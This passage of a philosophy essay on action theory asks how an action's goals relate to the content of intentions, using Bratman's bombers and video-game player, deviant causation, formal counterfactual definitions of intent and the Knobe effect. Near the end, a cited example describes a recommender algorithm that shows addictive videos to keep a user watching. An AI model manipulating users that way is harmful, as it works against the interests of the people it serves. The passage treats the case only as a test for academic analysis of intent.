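The content of the patient's intention matches his goal, but neither his intention nor his attempt succeeds. This is possible because "he intends to raise his arm" does not relate him to a particular raising of his arm. As Bratman points out, I can intend to start a car whether or not there is ever an event of my starting it. Being directed at an outcome does not relate the patient to a particular event either. We can identify his goal only by describing a kind of event, since no event of that kind occurred.

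Some philosophers doubt that the patient is in the same state as someone who succeeds. Levy (2021), in *Disjunctivism about Intending*, argues that acting with an intention is either doing the thing intentionally or performing some kind of failed intentional doing of it, and that success and failure have no state of intention in common. If he is right, no single state has a content that we could compare with the outcome in both cases. But we would still have to mention the arm's going up to explain what the patient failed to do, so what his attempt was directed at doesn't depend on whether Levy is right.

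Most desires that people never act on have no effect on what they do at the time. Bratman might want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper. If he stays at his desk, nothing he writes is directed at playing basketball. The climber is a harder case because his desire does have an effect. It represents an outcome, his being rid of the weight, and brings that outcome about by causing his grip to loosen. Even so, he didn't let go in order to be rid of the weight. In Searle's terms, as Pacherie explains, the loosening isn't an action because no intention in action comes between it and the desire.

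The basketball player intends less than he aims at. Bratman holds that people usually plan at a level of detail appropriate to their skills. A beginner may have to intend each step, but a practised player can intend just the shot. Suppose the player has recently injured his left foot, and notices as he shoots that he is stopping on it. Bratman would then say that he stops on that foot intentionally, though he may still intend only to take the shot. His movements also seem to be directed at stopping on that foot, because he adjusts his stride to bring it down in the right place.

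Butterfill and Sinigaglia discuss the same gap in the case of grasping. A precision grip with the left hand and a whole-hand grip with the right are different outcomes, though both are ways of grasping something. How a cook should grip a heavy frying pan depends on whether she is going to carry it or empty it, but she may intend only to pick it up. They think that a motor representation specifies the grip, and suggest that an intention can refer to an outcome by deferring to a motor representation of it, much as someone can order "whatever she's having" without knowing what it is. If so, the cook's intention may be as specific as her grip, but only because it defers to another state, and she might not be able to put its content into words.

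The drinker achieves only one of his two aims. He drinks what is in the glass, as he meant to, but he meant to do this only as a means to drinking a gin and tonic. An onlooker who knows that the glass contains petrol might say that the man is trying to drink petrol. In a sense this description picks out the right liquid, but it would lead people to expect him to keep drinking, when he will stop as soon as he tastes it.

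Oedipus is a different sort of case, because his action succeeds. He intends to marry Jocasta and does. Because Jocasta is his mother, marrying Jocasta and marrying his mother are the same event. So if an outcome is an event in the world, his action seems to have been directed at marrying his mother. But most people would not say that this was his goal. His intention represents the bride as Jocasta and not as his mother, and this difference cannot be in the wedding itself.

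Anyone who uses "goal" for outcomes has to choose how to count them. We can say that Oedipus's action was directed at the wedding, however we describe it, and treat the difference between descriptions as a difference in the content of his intention. Or we can count marrying Jocasta and marrying his mother as two outcomes, only one of which was his goal. The second option fits ordinary speech better, but it makes goals depend, as contents do, on how the agent conceives of things. Bratman meets a similar problem in explaining what it is for intentions to be consistent. He compares it to the question of how beliefs about Cicero should fit with beliefs about Tully, who is the same man, and doesn't try to solve it.

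### Two targets

The basketball player doesn't intend to stop on his left foot, but he could intend to without being irrational. Bratman also describes a video-game player who aims at two outcomes, although it would be irrational for him to intend both. Bratman uses this example to argue against what he calls the Simple View, that you do something intentionally only if you intend to do it.

His example has three stages. In the first, someone plays a difficult video game in which he has to guide a missile into a target. He is skilled but doubts that he will succeed. In the second, he plays two such games at once, one with each hand, since he is ambidextrous. In the third, the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets, and he knows this. If both are about to be hit at the same moment, the machines shut down. Hitting either target earns a reward, and he decides that trying for both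 is worth the risk of a shutdown. He hits target 1 in just the way he was trying to.

Bratman then argues as follows:

1. The player hits target 1 intentionally. He wanted to hit it, tried to, and succeeded through skill.
2. If the Simple View is true, it follows that he intended to hit target 1.
3. His attitude to target 2 was the same. He tried as hard to hit it and was just as doubtful of success. So if he intended to hit target 1, he also intended to hit target 2. It makes no difference that he missed, because people can intend things that they fail to do.
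4. Since he knew that he couldn't hit both, it would have been irrational for him to intend to hit target 1 and also intend to hit target 2.
5. He was not irrational, because trying for both was a sensible way to pursue the reward.

It follows that he did not have both intentions. Since he had both or neither, he had neither, and the Simple View is false.

A similar argument about goals assumes less, because it doesn't depend on which successes we count as intentional, a question on which people's judgements vary. The player aims to hit each target, whether or not he hits anything. If aiming at an outcome required intending it, he would intend to hit each target and would be irrational. He isn't, so aiming at an outcome does not require intending it.

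Paul Grice and Gilbert Harman hold that you intend to do something only if you believe that you will do it. The player doubts that he will hit even one target, so on their view he doesn't intend to hit any. This argument is shorter than Bratman's, but Bratman is unwilling to rely on their view. He says he might intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing that, once on his bicycle, he may well forget. His own argument requires only the demand for consistency that distinguishes intentions from desires.

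### Could the player intend both?

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that it would be irrational to intend both. One objection is that only plans for later have to be consistent, not what someone intends to do now. Bratman replies that the player may have planned his day around these games. His intentions about them remain part of that plan when he starts to play, so they still have to fit with the rest of it. Bratman adds that we expect beliefs about the present to be as consistent as beliefs about the future.

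Another view, which Setiya attributes to Hugh McCann, is that the demand for consistency applies but the player has good reason to violate it. McCann complains that Bratman posits too many states that resemble intentions. Bratman has to say that the player shoots "with the intention of" hitting target 1 without intending to hit it, and so has to treat that phrase as ambiguous. It would be simpler to say that the player intends to hit each target, and that the chance of a reward outweighs the usual pressure to be consistent.

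Bratman had already considered a reply of this kind in 1984. The reward gives the player a reason to try to hit each target, but he may need only to intend to try. If so, he can pursue the reward just as effectively without inconsistent intentions, and nothing outweighs the presumption against having them.

This answer works only if someone can try to hit a target without intending to hit it. In *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, Núñez (2020) sets out three arguments philosophers have given for thinking that it is not irrational to intend to hit each target. All three rely on the premise that something the player can rationally do involves intending to hit the targets. One argument is that trying to hit a target implies intending to hit it. Another is that having the goal of hitting a target just *is* intending to hit it, because to intend something is to have it as a settled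 object of pursuit. The third appeals to the Simple View, so it would not persuade Bratman.

The argument about having a goal is the most relevant here. The player is pursuing target 1, but Bratman can deny that he is settled on hitting it in the way that someone who intends to go to Daytona Beach is settled on going there. People generally revise their intentions when they notice a conflict between them, yet the player knows all along that he can't hit both targets and feels no need to give one up. McCann could answer that the player feels no such need because the reward has outweighed it. The example alone may not settle the matter, though Bratman's description has the advantage of explaining the player's behaviour without an exception to the rule that people revise conflicting intentions.

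Núñez suggests a different rule, that it is irrational to intend one thing while believing that *intending* it would prevent something else you intend. The player believes that hitting target 1 would prevent him from hitting target 2, but he doesn't believe that merely intending to hit target 1 would, because he isn't that good a shot. So the rule allows him to intend both. If target 1 were so easy that he would be sure to hit it once he intended to, the rule would forbid intending both, and doing so does then seem irrational.

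This proposal is modelled on a revision that philosophers have already made to the rule about means. John Broome describes someone who intends to fly to Venice tomorrow and has to wake at six to do it. A neighbour's donkey wakes him at six every morning, so he need not intend to wake then, because he will wake whether or not he intends to. The revised rule requires him to intend a means only if he believes that he has to intend it. Núñez thinks that consistency may work in the same way.

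Núñez doesn't argue that this rule should replace the stricter one. If it did, Bratman's argument would lose its fourth premise, and every goal might be an intended outcome after all. But the weaker rule would permit a woman who doubts that she will get either of two jobs to intend to start work in Leeds on Monday and also intend to start work in Cardiff that day. She can sensibly apply for both jobs, but a plan that includes both intentions wouldn't help her decide where to rent a flat. Bratman's reason for the stricter rule was that intentions have to combine into plans that people can use.

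### What else might he intend?

A defender of the Simple View can also deny that the player hit target 1 intentionally. Perhaps all he did intentionally was hit one of the two targets, and he could consistently intend that. Bratman accepts this description of some similar cases. In one, you shoot at a single target without knowing whether it is target 1 or target 2, because the labels are on the back. In another, two targets stand close together and you aim a single shot at the pair. If you hit target 1 in either case, you have intentionally hit one of the targets but perhaps have not intentionally hit target 1.

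The player's situation is different because he makes two attempts, each guided by a different target. He adjusts his aim at target 1 by watching target 1, and he ends that attempt when he sees that he has hit it. These facts are a good reason to say that the attempt is directed specifically at target 1, whatever we decide about the word "intentionally".

Bratman allows that the player may instead have conditional intentions, to hit target 1 if he can and to hit target 2 if he can. He also allows that the player may intend to try to hit each target, or just to hit one of the two. But he points out that none of these is simply an intention to hit target 1. Attributing one of them to the player avoids making his intentions inconsistent, but it means accepting that content and goal differ. The content includes a condition, an alternative or a reference to trying, whereas the goal of the player's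 right-hand movements, for example, is just to hit target 1.

Anyone who holds that the content of an intention is always the outcome aimed at must either follow McCann or appeal to partial intentions. A partial intention differs from a full one as being fairly confident differs from being sure. The player would then partly intend to hit each target, just as someone can be fairly confident of each of two rival explanations. Richard Holton and others have developed this idea.

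Bratman uses the term "motivational potential" to describe how an intention to do one thing can lead someone to do another thing intentionally. Hitting target 1 belongs to the motivational potential of the player's intention, meaning that the player could hit it intentionally while carrying out that intention. Bratman admits that the term names this possibility without explaining it. As part of an explanation, he offers rough sufficient conditions. Someone does a thing intentionally if he wants to do it and for that reason intends to try, does it while carrying out that intention, does it in the way he was trying to, and succeeds because of his skills.

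Under these conditions, the player wants to hit target 1, so his desire represents the outcome that his attempt is directed at. His intention to try to hit target 1 also represents that outcome, but only as what he is trying for. If the argument succeeds, it therefore shows that the state that represents the outcome need not be an intention to bring it about. It does not show that someone can aim at an outcome without representing it.

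### How goals combine

The player's difficulty comes from having both desires, since either alone would be harmless. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, ask more generally how goal representations combine with one another and with what an agent knows. They use "goal" to mean a mental state, called a goal-state here.

Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon may also want to avoid injury. These two goals combine into the goal of running it without getting injured. She still goes for practice runs, but she lengthens them only gradually. If she learns that regular stretching prevents injuries, she will start to stretch, although stretching was not part of either original goal. Abel and Ho call goal representations compositional because they combine systematically with one another and with knowledge.

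Combining goals is different from combining the behaviour that each would produce. Suppose a rat can see a large piece of cheese straight ahead, a small blue piece off to one side and a small pink piece off to the other. If its goal is to reach the large piece and one of the small ones, its best route bends towards that small piece. The average of the route for blue and the route for pink may run straight to the large piece and miss both small ones. A rat whose goal was to get all three pieces would instead collect both small ones on its way to the large one.

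So the content of a goal-state doesn't by itself determine what an agent will do. A rat that wants the blue piece takes a different route if it also wants the pink one. Adding a goal can even defeat the purpose of existing goals. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and motivates herself with the goal of improving on the previous day's time. If she rewards only improvement, her best strategy is to slow down on some days so that she can improve again on others. To prevent this, she also has to count getting slower as a loss.

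Abel and Ho compare goal representations to sentences, which have both a form and a meaning. Their main example is reinforcement learning, where an agent's goal takes the form of a reward function that assigns a number to each experience. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own. They propose that reward functions get their meaning from preferences between policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not which policies are best, so the original and doubled reward functions have the same meaning.

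The form of a representation can also limit what it can mean. Abel and Ho cite a 2021 result by Abel and others that, for some ways of dividing policies into good and bad, no reward function that depends only on the most recent state will rank every good policy above every bad one. Butterfill and Sinigaglia make a similar point about maps, which can show a route but can't represent everything a sentence can.

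This is another way for a content to differ from an outcome, because a preference between ways of acting isn't an outcome. But Abel and Ho use "meaning" in a slightly different sense from "content" here. They count eating out less and cooking at home more as semantically similar goals, though the second may be a better start for planning, since it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. Yet someone who ate toast at home instead of going to restaurants would eat out less without cooking more. Two goals can therefore have different conditions of satisfaction even if they would lead the same person to behave in nearly the same way.

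### From state to goal and back

The fact that an agent has a state representing an outcome doesn't show that the agent's action is directed at that outcome. Suppose a climber is holding another man on a rope, the man falls, and the police find the climber's diary, in which he wrote that he longed to be rid of the weight. The police need to know whether he let go in order to be rid of it. The diary is good evidence that he had the desire, but he could have had it even if his hands slipped or he let go to save a third climber. Evidence that the desire caused his grip to loosen wouldn't be enough either, because it may have done so by unnerving him.

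The inference also fails for intentions. Someone who intends to get fit may take the stairs only because the lift is broken. Her intention represents her getting fit, and climbing the stairs will help, but she isn't climbing them in order to get fit.

The converse inference, from "this action is directed at a certain outcome" to "the agent has a state that represents that outcome", can be mistaken. An onlooker at the arcade can see that the player is aiming at target 1. If she concludes that he intends to hit it, and reasons the same way about target 2, she will think he has made a foolish mistake about what the machines allow. On Bratman's account he has made no mistake, and she was wrong to assume that he intends whatever he aims at. Someone who counts the wedding as a single outcome would make a similar error if they concluded that Oedipus had a thought about marrying his mother.

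In both cases the agent does represent the outcome in some way. The player wants to hit target 1, and Oedipus represents the wedding as a wedding to Jocasta. So the cases show only that, from the fact that an action is directed at an outcome, we can't infer that the agent has a particular kind of state or represents the outcome in a particular way. We also can't infer that the agent has any state at all that represents the outcome, because we can say that a leaf-cutter ant's cutting is directed at feeding the fungus without settling whether any state of the ant represents this.

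## Outcomes an agent causes without aiming at them

A desire or intention can bring about an outcome that the agent's action isn't directed at. Sometimes this happens by accident, as when a climber's desire to be rid of his partner's weight unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. Philosophers call this deviant causation. In other cases the agent is in full control and knows what will happen. A pilot who bombs a factory may be certain that the explosion will kill people nearby, although he isn't trying to kill them.

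### Climbers, nephews and wild pigs

Davidson introduced the climber in *Freedom to Act* (1973) as a counterexample to analyses of intentional action, including one of his own. Adding another state to the climber's desire and belief doesn't rule out the case. If we require that the desire and belief first cause a desire to loosen his hold, Davidson replies that we would then have to ask how they caused this new desire and how it loosened his hold. Appealing to an intention doesn't help either. Keil points out in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* that the climber might decide to let go immediately and lose control of his hands because he has just decided to.

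Roderick Chisholm describes a nephew who wants to kill his uncle. While driving to his uncle's house, the nephew becomes so agitated by his plan that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The nephew's desire caused the death he wanted, but he didn't run the man over in order to kill his uncle.

Davidson also discusses an example of Daniel Bennett's. A man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The gunman pulled the trigger intentionally, and events departed from his plan only afterwards, whereas in the climber's case the odd step came before his hands moved.

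It doesn't matter whether the odd part happens inside or outside the agent's body. Keil reports Ralf Stoecker's case of a man who tries to cure his nausea by injecting himself with a substance that has no effect. He is so clumsy with the needle that the pain makes him vomit, which cures him. The accident happens inside his body, but like the stampede, it follows an intentional act.

Keil groups the nephew with the gunman because the nephew was doing something intentionally. This grouping seems doubtful if agitation made the nephew lose control. He was driving intentionally, but the climber was also climbing intentionally, and neither man controlled the movement that did the harm. It was also an accident that the pedestrian was his uncle. If the nephew had deliberately driven at a stranger who happened to be his uncle, he would have controlled the movement and been mistaken only about whom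 he was killing.

Deviance after the movement is a problem for theories of intentional action, but much less of one for theories of goals. We may deny that the gunman killed his victim intentionally, but his shot was still directed at the victim's death. An account that implies the climber's hands opened in order to get rid of the weight, however, attributes a goal to a movement that had none.

The usual way to handle the gunman case is to require events to follow the agent's plan. David Armstrong's version requires the causal chain to match the agent's practical reasoning, at least roughly. The gunman's case fails this requirement because he expected the bullet to kill his victim, and it didn't. Keil objects that events always depart from our plans a little, and that plans are rarely detailed enough to show which departures matter. If the bullet had glanced off a belt buckle before entering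 the man's chest, most people would probably still say that the gunman killed him intentionally.

### Keeping a movement on course

In 1978 Harry Frankfurt argued that it is a mistake to explain action, as causal theories do, by what comes before a movement rather than by what the agent does while it is happening. On his view, a purposive movement is one that the agent guides. In his example, a driver whose car is coasting downhill may do nothing for a while because he is satisfied with its speed and direction, but he is still guiding the car if he is ready to brake or steer. The climber isn't guiding his hands in this way when they open.

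Causalists can accept much of this. As Levy notes in *Disjunctivism about Intending*, they can say that an intention in action lasts throughout the action and guides it. But an intention can last without guiding anything, because to guide an action it has to be able to correct it. In the earlier example, a man intends to shake as a signal to his confederate, and shakes because the intention makes him nervous. The intention might keep him nervous and shaking for a full minute, but it wouldn't make him shake harder if the confederate failed to notice.

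Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop therefore require an agent's movements to be sensitive to what the agent is trying to do and to information about how to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies such a condition to the climber. His hands would have opened the same way if the rope had been stickier, and he wouldn't have changed what he did if he had realised that a safety latch fastened the rope to his hips. A climber letting go on purpose would have pulled his fingers off the sticky rope and undone the latch.

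This seems to be the right diagnosis of the climber, but it doesn't give a definition. Some movements, such as flicking a switch, are over too quickly to correct, though a defender can answer that the person would have pushed harder if she had known the switch was stiff. Cases where the sensitivity depends on someone else are harder. Suppose a neurologist reads a paralysed man's intentions and stimulates his muscles so that his arm does whatever he intends, correcting it as it moves. The arm is sensitive to his intention, but perhaps the neurologist is the one raising it. Requiring the corrections to run through the man's own nervous system would exclude this case, but it would exclude too much. If an implant did the neurologist's job automatically, it would be natural to say that the man raised his arm himself.

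Alvin Goldman thought philosophers could leave the details to neurophysiology. Keil replies that there is no distinction in nature between normal and deviant causal chains. He compares deviant chains to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effect only in that nobody wants them. The comparison counts against the idea that deviance is a physical property, but it counts less against accounts that appeal to sensitivity. A heater controlled by a thermostat differs physically from one that is stuck on, even if both keep the room at twenty degrees. So scientists could find out whether an intention was controlling a movement, but philosophers would still have to say which kinds of control matter.

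### Can intentional action be broken into parts?

No solution to the problem of deviance has won general agreement, and some philosophers think this is because intentional action can't be analysed into a mental state and a movement that it causes. Levy calls this approach "action first". He compares deviance to the Gettier problem about knowledge. Someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time has a true belief about the time and a good reason for it, but doesn't know the time. Attempts to define knowledge by adding conditions have kept running into new counterexamples. Perhaps we should treat both knowledge and intentional action as basic.

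Levy also reports Richard Holton's argument that intentional actions are not made of separable parts. Holton thinks that if they were, combining the mental part of one intentional action with the circumstances of another should always produce an intentional action, but it may not. Causalists, however, have always said that the parts must also stand in the right relation. A key that opens one door may not open another, but this doesn't show that unlocking a door involves something more basic than a key and a lock that fit each other.

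Davidson took a position between the two sides. He gave up on defining the right way for attitudes to cause an action but still thought that they do cause it. Keil defends this "defeatism". He thinks that excluding every deviant case would require exceptionless laws connecting mental states with actions, and he follows Davidson in denying that there are any.

Taking action as basic also has a drawback for a theory of goals. We can say that the climber's loosening grip has no goal because it isn't an action. But we can explain why Larry's trip to the barber is directed at a haircut and not at a soda only by saying that he was intentionally getting a haircut. Sensitivity explains more, even if it can't provide a definition. If Larry hears on the way that Gus has put away his scissors for the day, he will turn round or look for another barber. Sensitivity also fits the idea that a goal-state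 coordinates an action, since the climber's desire represents an outcome and causes a movement without coordinating anything.

### Two bombers

Bomber pilots control what they do, so we can't use guidance in general to identify which of the effects they foresee are goals. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman compares two such pilots. Terror Bomber plans to kill the children in an enemy school so that the frightened population will give up the war. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions factory, knowing that his bombs will also kill the children in the school next to it. He has thought about this and decided to go ahead. Both men expect to shorten the war and to kill the children, but only Terror Bomber intends to kill them.

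Bratman supports this verdict by asking whether each man reasons about the deaths as he would about an intended outcome. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, so he needs to know when they will be at school and which bombs will penetrate the roof. Strategic Bomber needs to know such things about the factory. He expects to kill the children, but he has no reason to look for a way to do it.

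Terror Bomber's intention to kill the children also rules out some of his other plans. Suppose each man considers ordering a troop movement that would be useful elsewhere but would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. Terror Bomber can't order it without wrecking his plan, but Strategic Bomber can. The test has to be about plans that would *prevent* the deaths, because neither man can sensibly make a plan that relies on the children being alive next week. Both believe the children will be dead by then, and Strategic Bomber is restricted by that belief, not by any intention to kill them.

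Bratman's remaining test is what each man would do if things changed. If the children moved to another building, Terror Bomber would change course to follow them, because he is guiding his plane towards them. Strategic Bomber is guiding his plane towards the factory and would keep flying there.

Some of these tests are better evidence of a goal than others. Bratman's video-game player aims at each of two targets while knowing that he can't hit both. So if an agent doesn't rule out plans that conflict with an outcome, this may show only that he doesn't intend the outcome, and he may still be aiming at it. We can better judge whether he is aiming at it by checking whether he looks for means to it and adjusts his movements to bring it about.

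We also can't use the tests to determine whether Strategic Bomber kills the children *intentionally*, since Bratman denies that killing them intentionally would require intending to kill them. In a variation on Anscombe's pump example, a man is paid to pump water into a house and keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. Setiya says that this man poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intends nor wants to harm them. If Setiya is right, someone can do something intentionally without its being a goal of his action.

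### Does Terror Bomber need anyone to die?

Jonathan Bennett raised a difficulty for the comparison. To frighten the population into giving up, Terror Bomber needs people to believe until the war ends that the children are dead, but he doesn't need the children to be dead. If they all survived unnoticed in a cellar, his plan would work just as well. Their deaths may then seem to be a side effect for him too. Philosophers call this the closeness problem, since many of them want to count the deaths as intended because they are so closely connected with what he does intend.

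In ethics, the doctrine of double effect holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or as a means. Suppose Terror Bomber, who bombs children to terrorize the enemy, can say that he intended only that the children should *seem* dead. Then the doctrine no longer gives grounds to condemn him for intending to kill them.

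By Bratman's tests, Terror Bomber still aims to kill the children so long as he plans to make them seem dead by killing them. He looks for a way to kill them and follows them if they move. He would lose interest in killing them if he found that he could deceive everyone without doing it, but people often drop a means when they find they don't need it. Someone who takes the train to Leeds to see her sister would get off if she learned that her sister was visiting London, but she was still trying to get to Leeds when she boarded.

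A harder case is another bomber who plans only to flatten the school, because he expects people who see the ruins to conclude that the children are dead. He knows the children will die, but his plan doesn't depend on it. He tracks the building, not the children, and would change nothing if he learned that they had secretly gone to the cellar. By Bratman's tests, he isn't aiming at their deaths. That may be correct, and if so, the moral objection to what he does can't depend on whether their deaths were his goal.

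### What the agent would give up the action for

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define a similar idea formally. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if he wouldn't have acted had his action made no difference to it. They represent a situation with variables, such as whether the children die, and equations for how some variables affect others. The agent assigns probabilities to what might happen and a utility to each complete result.

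Let EU(*a*) be the expected utility of doing *a*. Let EU(*b*, *X* fixed) be the expected utility of doing *b* instead, while the variables in the set *X* keep the values that *a* would have given them. An agent who does *a* intends to affect a variable if it belongs to some set *X* such that:

1. EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, *X* fixed) for at least one alternative *b* that we are comparing with *a*.
2. No smaller set taken from *X* meets this condition.

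So *X* contains just those results that would leave the agent with no reason to prefer *a* if he could have them anyway.

To apply this to the bombers, suppose that each man assigns 100 to an early end to the war, −20 to the children's deaths and −5 to the cost of the raid. Each is certain of what will happen, and the alternative is to stay at the base, which has a utility of 0. For either man, bombing is worth 100 − 20 − 5 = 75. In Terror Bomber's model, the bombing causes the deaths and the deaths end the war. In Strategic Bomber's, the bombing causes the deaths and also destroys the factory, but only the factory's destruction ends the war. The table shows what staying at the base would be worth if one result of the raid happened anyway:

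| Result that happens anyway | Terror Bomber stays | Strategic Bomber stays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| The children die | 100 − 20 = 80 | −20 |
| The factory is destroyed | Not in his model | 100 |
| The war ends early | 100 | 100 |

If the children were going to die anyway, Terror Bomber would do better to stay at the base, since 80 is more than 75. He therefore intends to affect whether they die, as well as whether the war ends. Strategic Bomber would still fly, because staying would be worth only −20. If the deaths and the factory's destruction were both guaranteed, staying would be worth 80, but guaranteeing the factory's destruction alone is enough to make staying better, so the second condition excludes the deaths. He intends to destroy the factory and end the war, but not to kill the children.

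The definition allows for sets of results because people may act for several reasons at once. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and that each death is worth 50 to him. Planting the bomb is then worth 100, if we ignore the risk of jail. If only one of them were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 50, so Louis would still plant the bomb. If both were going to die anyway, he would have no reason to plant it. Under the definition, he therefore intends to affect both, which is the correct result.

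They then define what it is to intend a particular result. The agent must intend to affect the relevant variable and believe that his action could lead to the result, and no other result he thinks could follow may have a higher expected utility. A surgeon whose patient dies on the table intended to affect whether the patient lived, but the result she intended was his recovery. The bombers' raids have only one possible result in this example, so this step changes nothing, and Terror Bomber intends that the children die.

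### How much depends on the model

The verdict on Terror Bomber stays the same if we add a variable for whether the children seem dead, provided that they seem dead *because* they are dead. If their deaths were fixed, they would seem dead too, and the war would end without a raid. The verdict is different for the man who only wants to flatten the school. In his model, the bombing destroys the building, which both kills the children and makes them seem dead. Fixing their deaths alone would no longer end the war, so staying would be worth −20, and by the definition he doesn't intend to kill them.

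Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same dependence in a version of the trolley problem, where someone diverts a runaway trolley so that it hits one man and stops before it reaches five others. The agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him if the model has separate variables for the hit and the death, but intends his death if a single variable covers both. They suggest that the single variable suits an agent who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. So the definition doesn't solve the closeness problem, but it shows which facts about the agent's view of the situation we would need to settle first.

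The definition has a different problem if Terror Bomber hates the children and assigns +30 to their deaths. Bombing is then worth 100 + 30 − 5 = 125. Fixing the deaths would make staying worth 130, which is more than bombing. Fixing only the end of the war would make staying worth 100, which is less, and the set containing both outcomes isn't minimal. According to the definition, he therefore no longer intends to end the war, although ending it is worth more to him than anything else. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case with the same structure, in which a student's studying will bring her good grades and then a job. They deal with it by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, and a variable for the bomber's satisfaction would work in the same way. But someone would have to notice that the original answer was wrong before adding the variable.

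The answer also depends on which alternatives we consider. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when he could have taken one with the same pay that would please his parents. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her when the alternative is not working, but only to impress her when the alternative is the other job. This is reasonable if we are asking why he chose this job over the other. It is less clear that his action stops being directed at earning money when we change the comparison.

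Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, find two faults in the definition of intending a particular result. Their example is a recommender algorithm that shows addictive videos to keep a user watching. Its best possible result is that the user falls asleep with the app running, but the algorithm can't influence whether this happens. The definition implies that the algorithm intends this result but not the ordinary watching for which it chose the videos. Ward and colleagues fix outcomes only in particular circumstances, and require both the set of circumstances and the set of outcomes to be minimal. This excludes cases in which the user would have watched anyway. They prove that, on their definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in its own model of the world.

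Neither definition explains the climber's case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an action is intended only if the agent had an alternative and no alternative had a higher expected utility. This works for Chisholm's nephew, who had no reason to think that the pedestrian was his uncle and would have preferred to miss him. The climber would have preferred to let go, so they say that by the time he let go, he had no alternatives. That may be true, but a theory of deviance has to explain why his letting go wasn't up to him, and their answer assumes that it wasn't.

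### The chairman and the environment

In law, people can be guilty of harms they didn't aim at. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of intent to someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance. On that account, the bomber doesn't intend the passengers' deaths, as he could argue in court. The paper therefore adds a category of "oblique" intent for outcomes that are sufficiently likely to occur if the agent gets what he intends. This makes the bomber liable for the deaths even though they were not his goal.

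Ordinary judgements about what people do intentionally seem to depend on more than probability. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read one of two stories. In both, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits. He adds that it will also harm the environment in one story, and help it in the other. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environmental effect and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and has the predicted effect.

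The chairman has the same attitude in both stories, and the formal definition gives the same result for both. If he assigns a value of 100 to the profit and 0 to the environment, he would give up the programme for another way to get the same profit, but not for another way to get only the same effect on the environment. Yet 82 per cent of those who read about the harm said he harmed the environment intentionally, while 77 per cent of those who read about the help said he did not help it intentionally. Knobe got a similar result from 42 people who read about a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill. When his order sent soldiers into the line of fire, 77 per cent said he put them there intentionally. When it took them out of the line of fire, 70 per cent said he did not do so intentionally.

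Many Labs 2, a 2018 project that repeated 28 psychology studies in many countries, found the same asymmetry among several thousand participants. Its cause is less certain. Knobe also asked how much blame or praise the agents deserved on a scale from 0 to 6, and the averages were 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise. He suggested that people are more willing to blame than to praise, and that this makes them more willing to call a side effect intentional when they think it is bad. Across both experiments, the ratings were correlated with judgements about intentional action (*r* = 0.53). But the harmful stories produced both higher ratings and more "intentionally" answers, so the two would probably be correlated even if neither affected the other.

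*The Knobe Effect*, a review of the debate, divides the explanations into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that don't. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman thought the answers might reflect how people use the word "intentionally". Someone who says that the chairman "didn't harm the environment intentionally" seems to be excusing him, so participants who want to blame him may say that he harmed it intentionally. Knobe noted in his reply that Adams and Steadman accepted his finding about ordinary language but questioned what it showed about the concept.

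Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, offered an explanation that doesn't depend on morality. He suggested that people see the harm as a cost the chairman accepts for the sake of profit, and that they regard accepting a cost as intentional. In one of his examples, a man orders the largest smoothie in a shop and says he doesn't care that it costs a dollar more than it used to. People tend to say he paid the extra dollar intentionally. If he instead says he doesn't care that it comes in a free commemorative cup, they are less likely to say he got the cup intentionally. Paying an extra dollar isn't immoral, so blame can't be the whole explanation.

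None of these explanations requires people to think that the chairman was aiming at the harm. Knobe asked whether he harmed the environment intentionally, not whether he was trying to harm it, and in the story he clearly wasn't trying to. If the vice-president offered him a free filter that would prevent the damage without reducing profits, he would have no reason to refuse it. Someone who concluded that harming the environment was one of his goals, because he harmed it intentionally, would expect him to refuse.

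## Actions directed at outcomes without an intention

In Knobe's story, the chairman harms the environment without aiming to. Bratman's basketball player does aim to stop on his left foot as he shoots, though he may intend only to take the shot.

Butterfill and Sinigaglia think a motor representation can direct a movement that the agent hasn't planned. They argue that some motor representations represent outcomes, such as grasping or tearing, and guide actions much as intentions do, but are not intentions.

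### Grasping to eat and grasping to place

A motor representation might represent only joint angles and muscle contractions. To find out whether motor processes also represent outcomes, researchers have to separate outcomes from movements, which they can do by varying one while keeping the other the same.

Rozzi and Coudé (2015), in *Grasping actions and social interaction*, review single-neuron recordings from macaque monkeys. Some neurons in F5, an area near the front of the brain that helps control the hands and mouth, fire when a monkey grasps something, whether it uses its right hand, its left hand or its mouth. In one experiment, monkeys learned to pick things up with two kinds of pliers. Ordinary pliers grip when the hand closes, but "reverse" pliers grip when it opens. Some F5 neurons fired as the monkey grasped the object with either tool, although the two tools required opposite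 finger movements.

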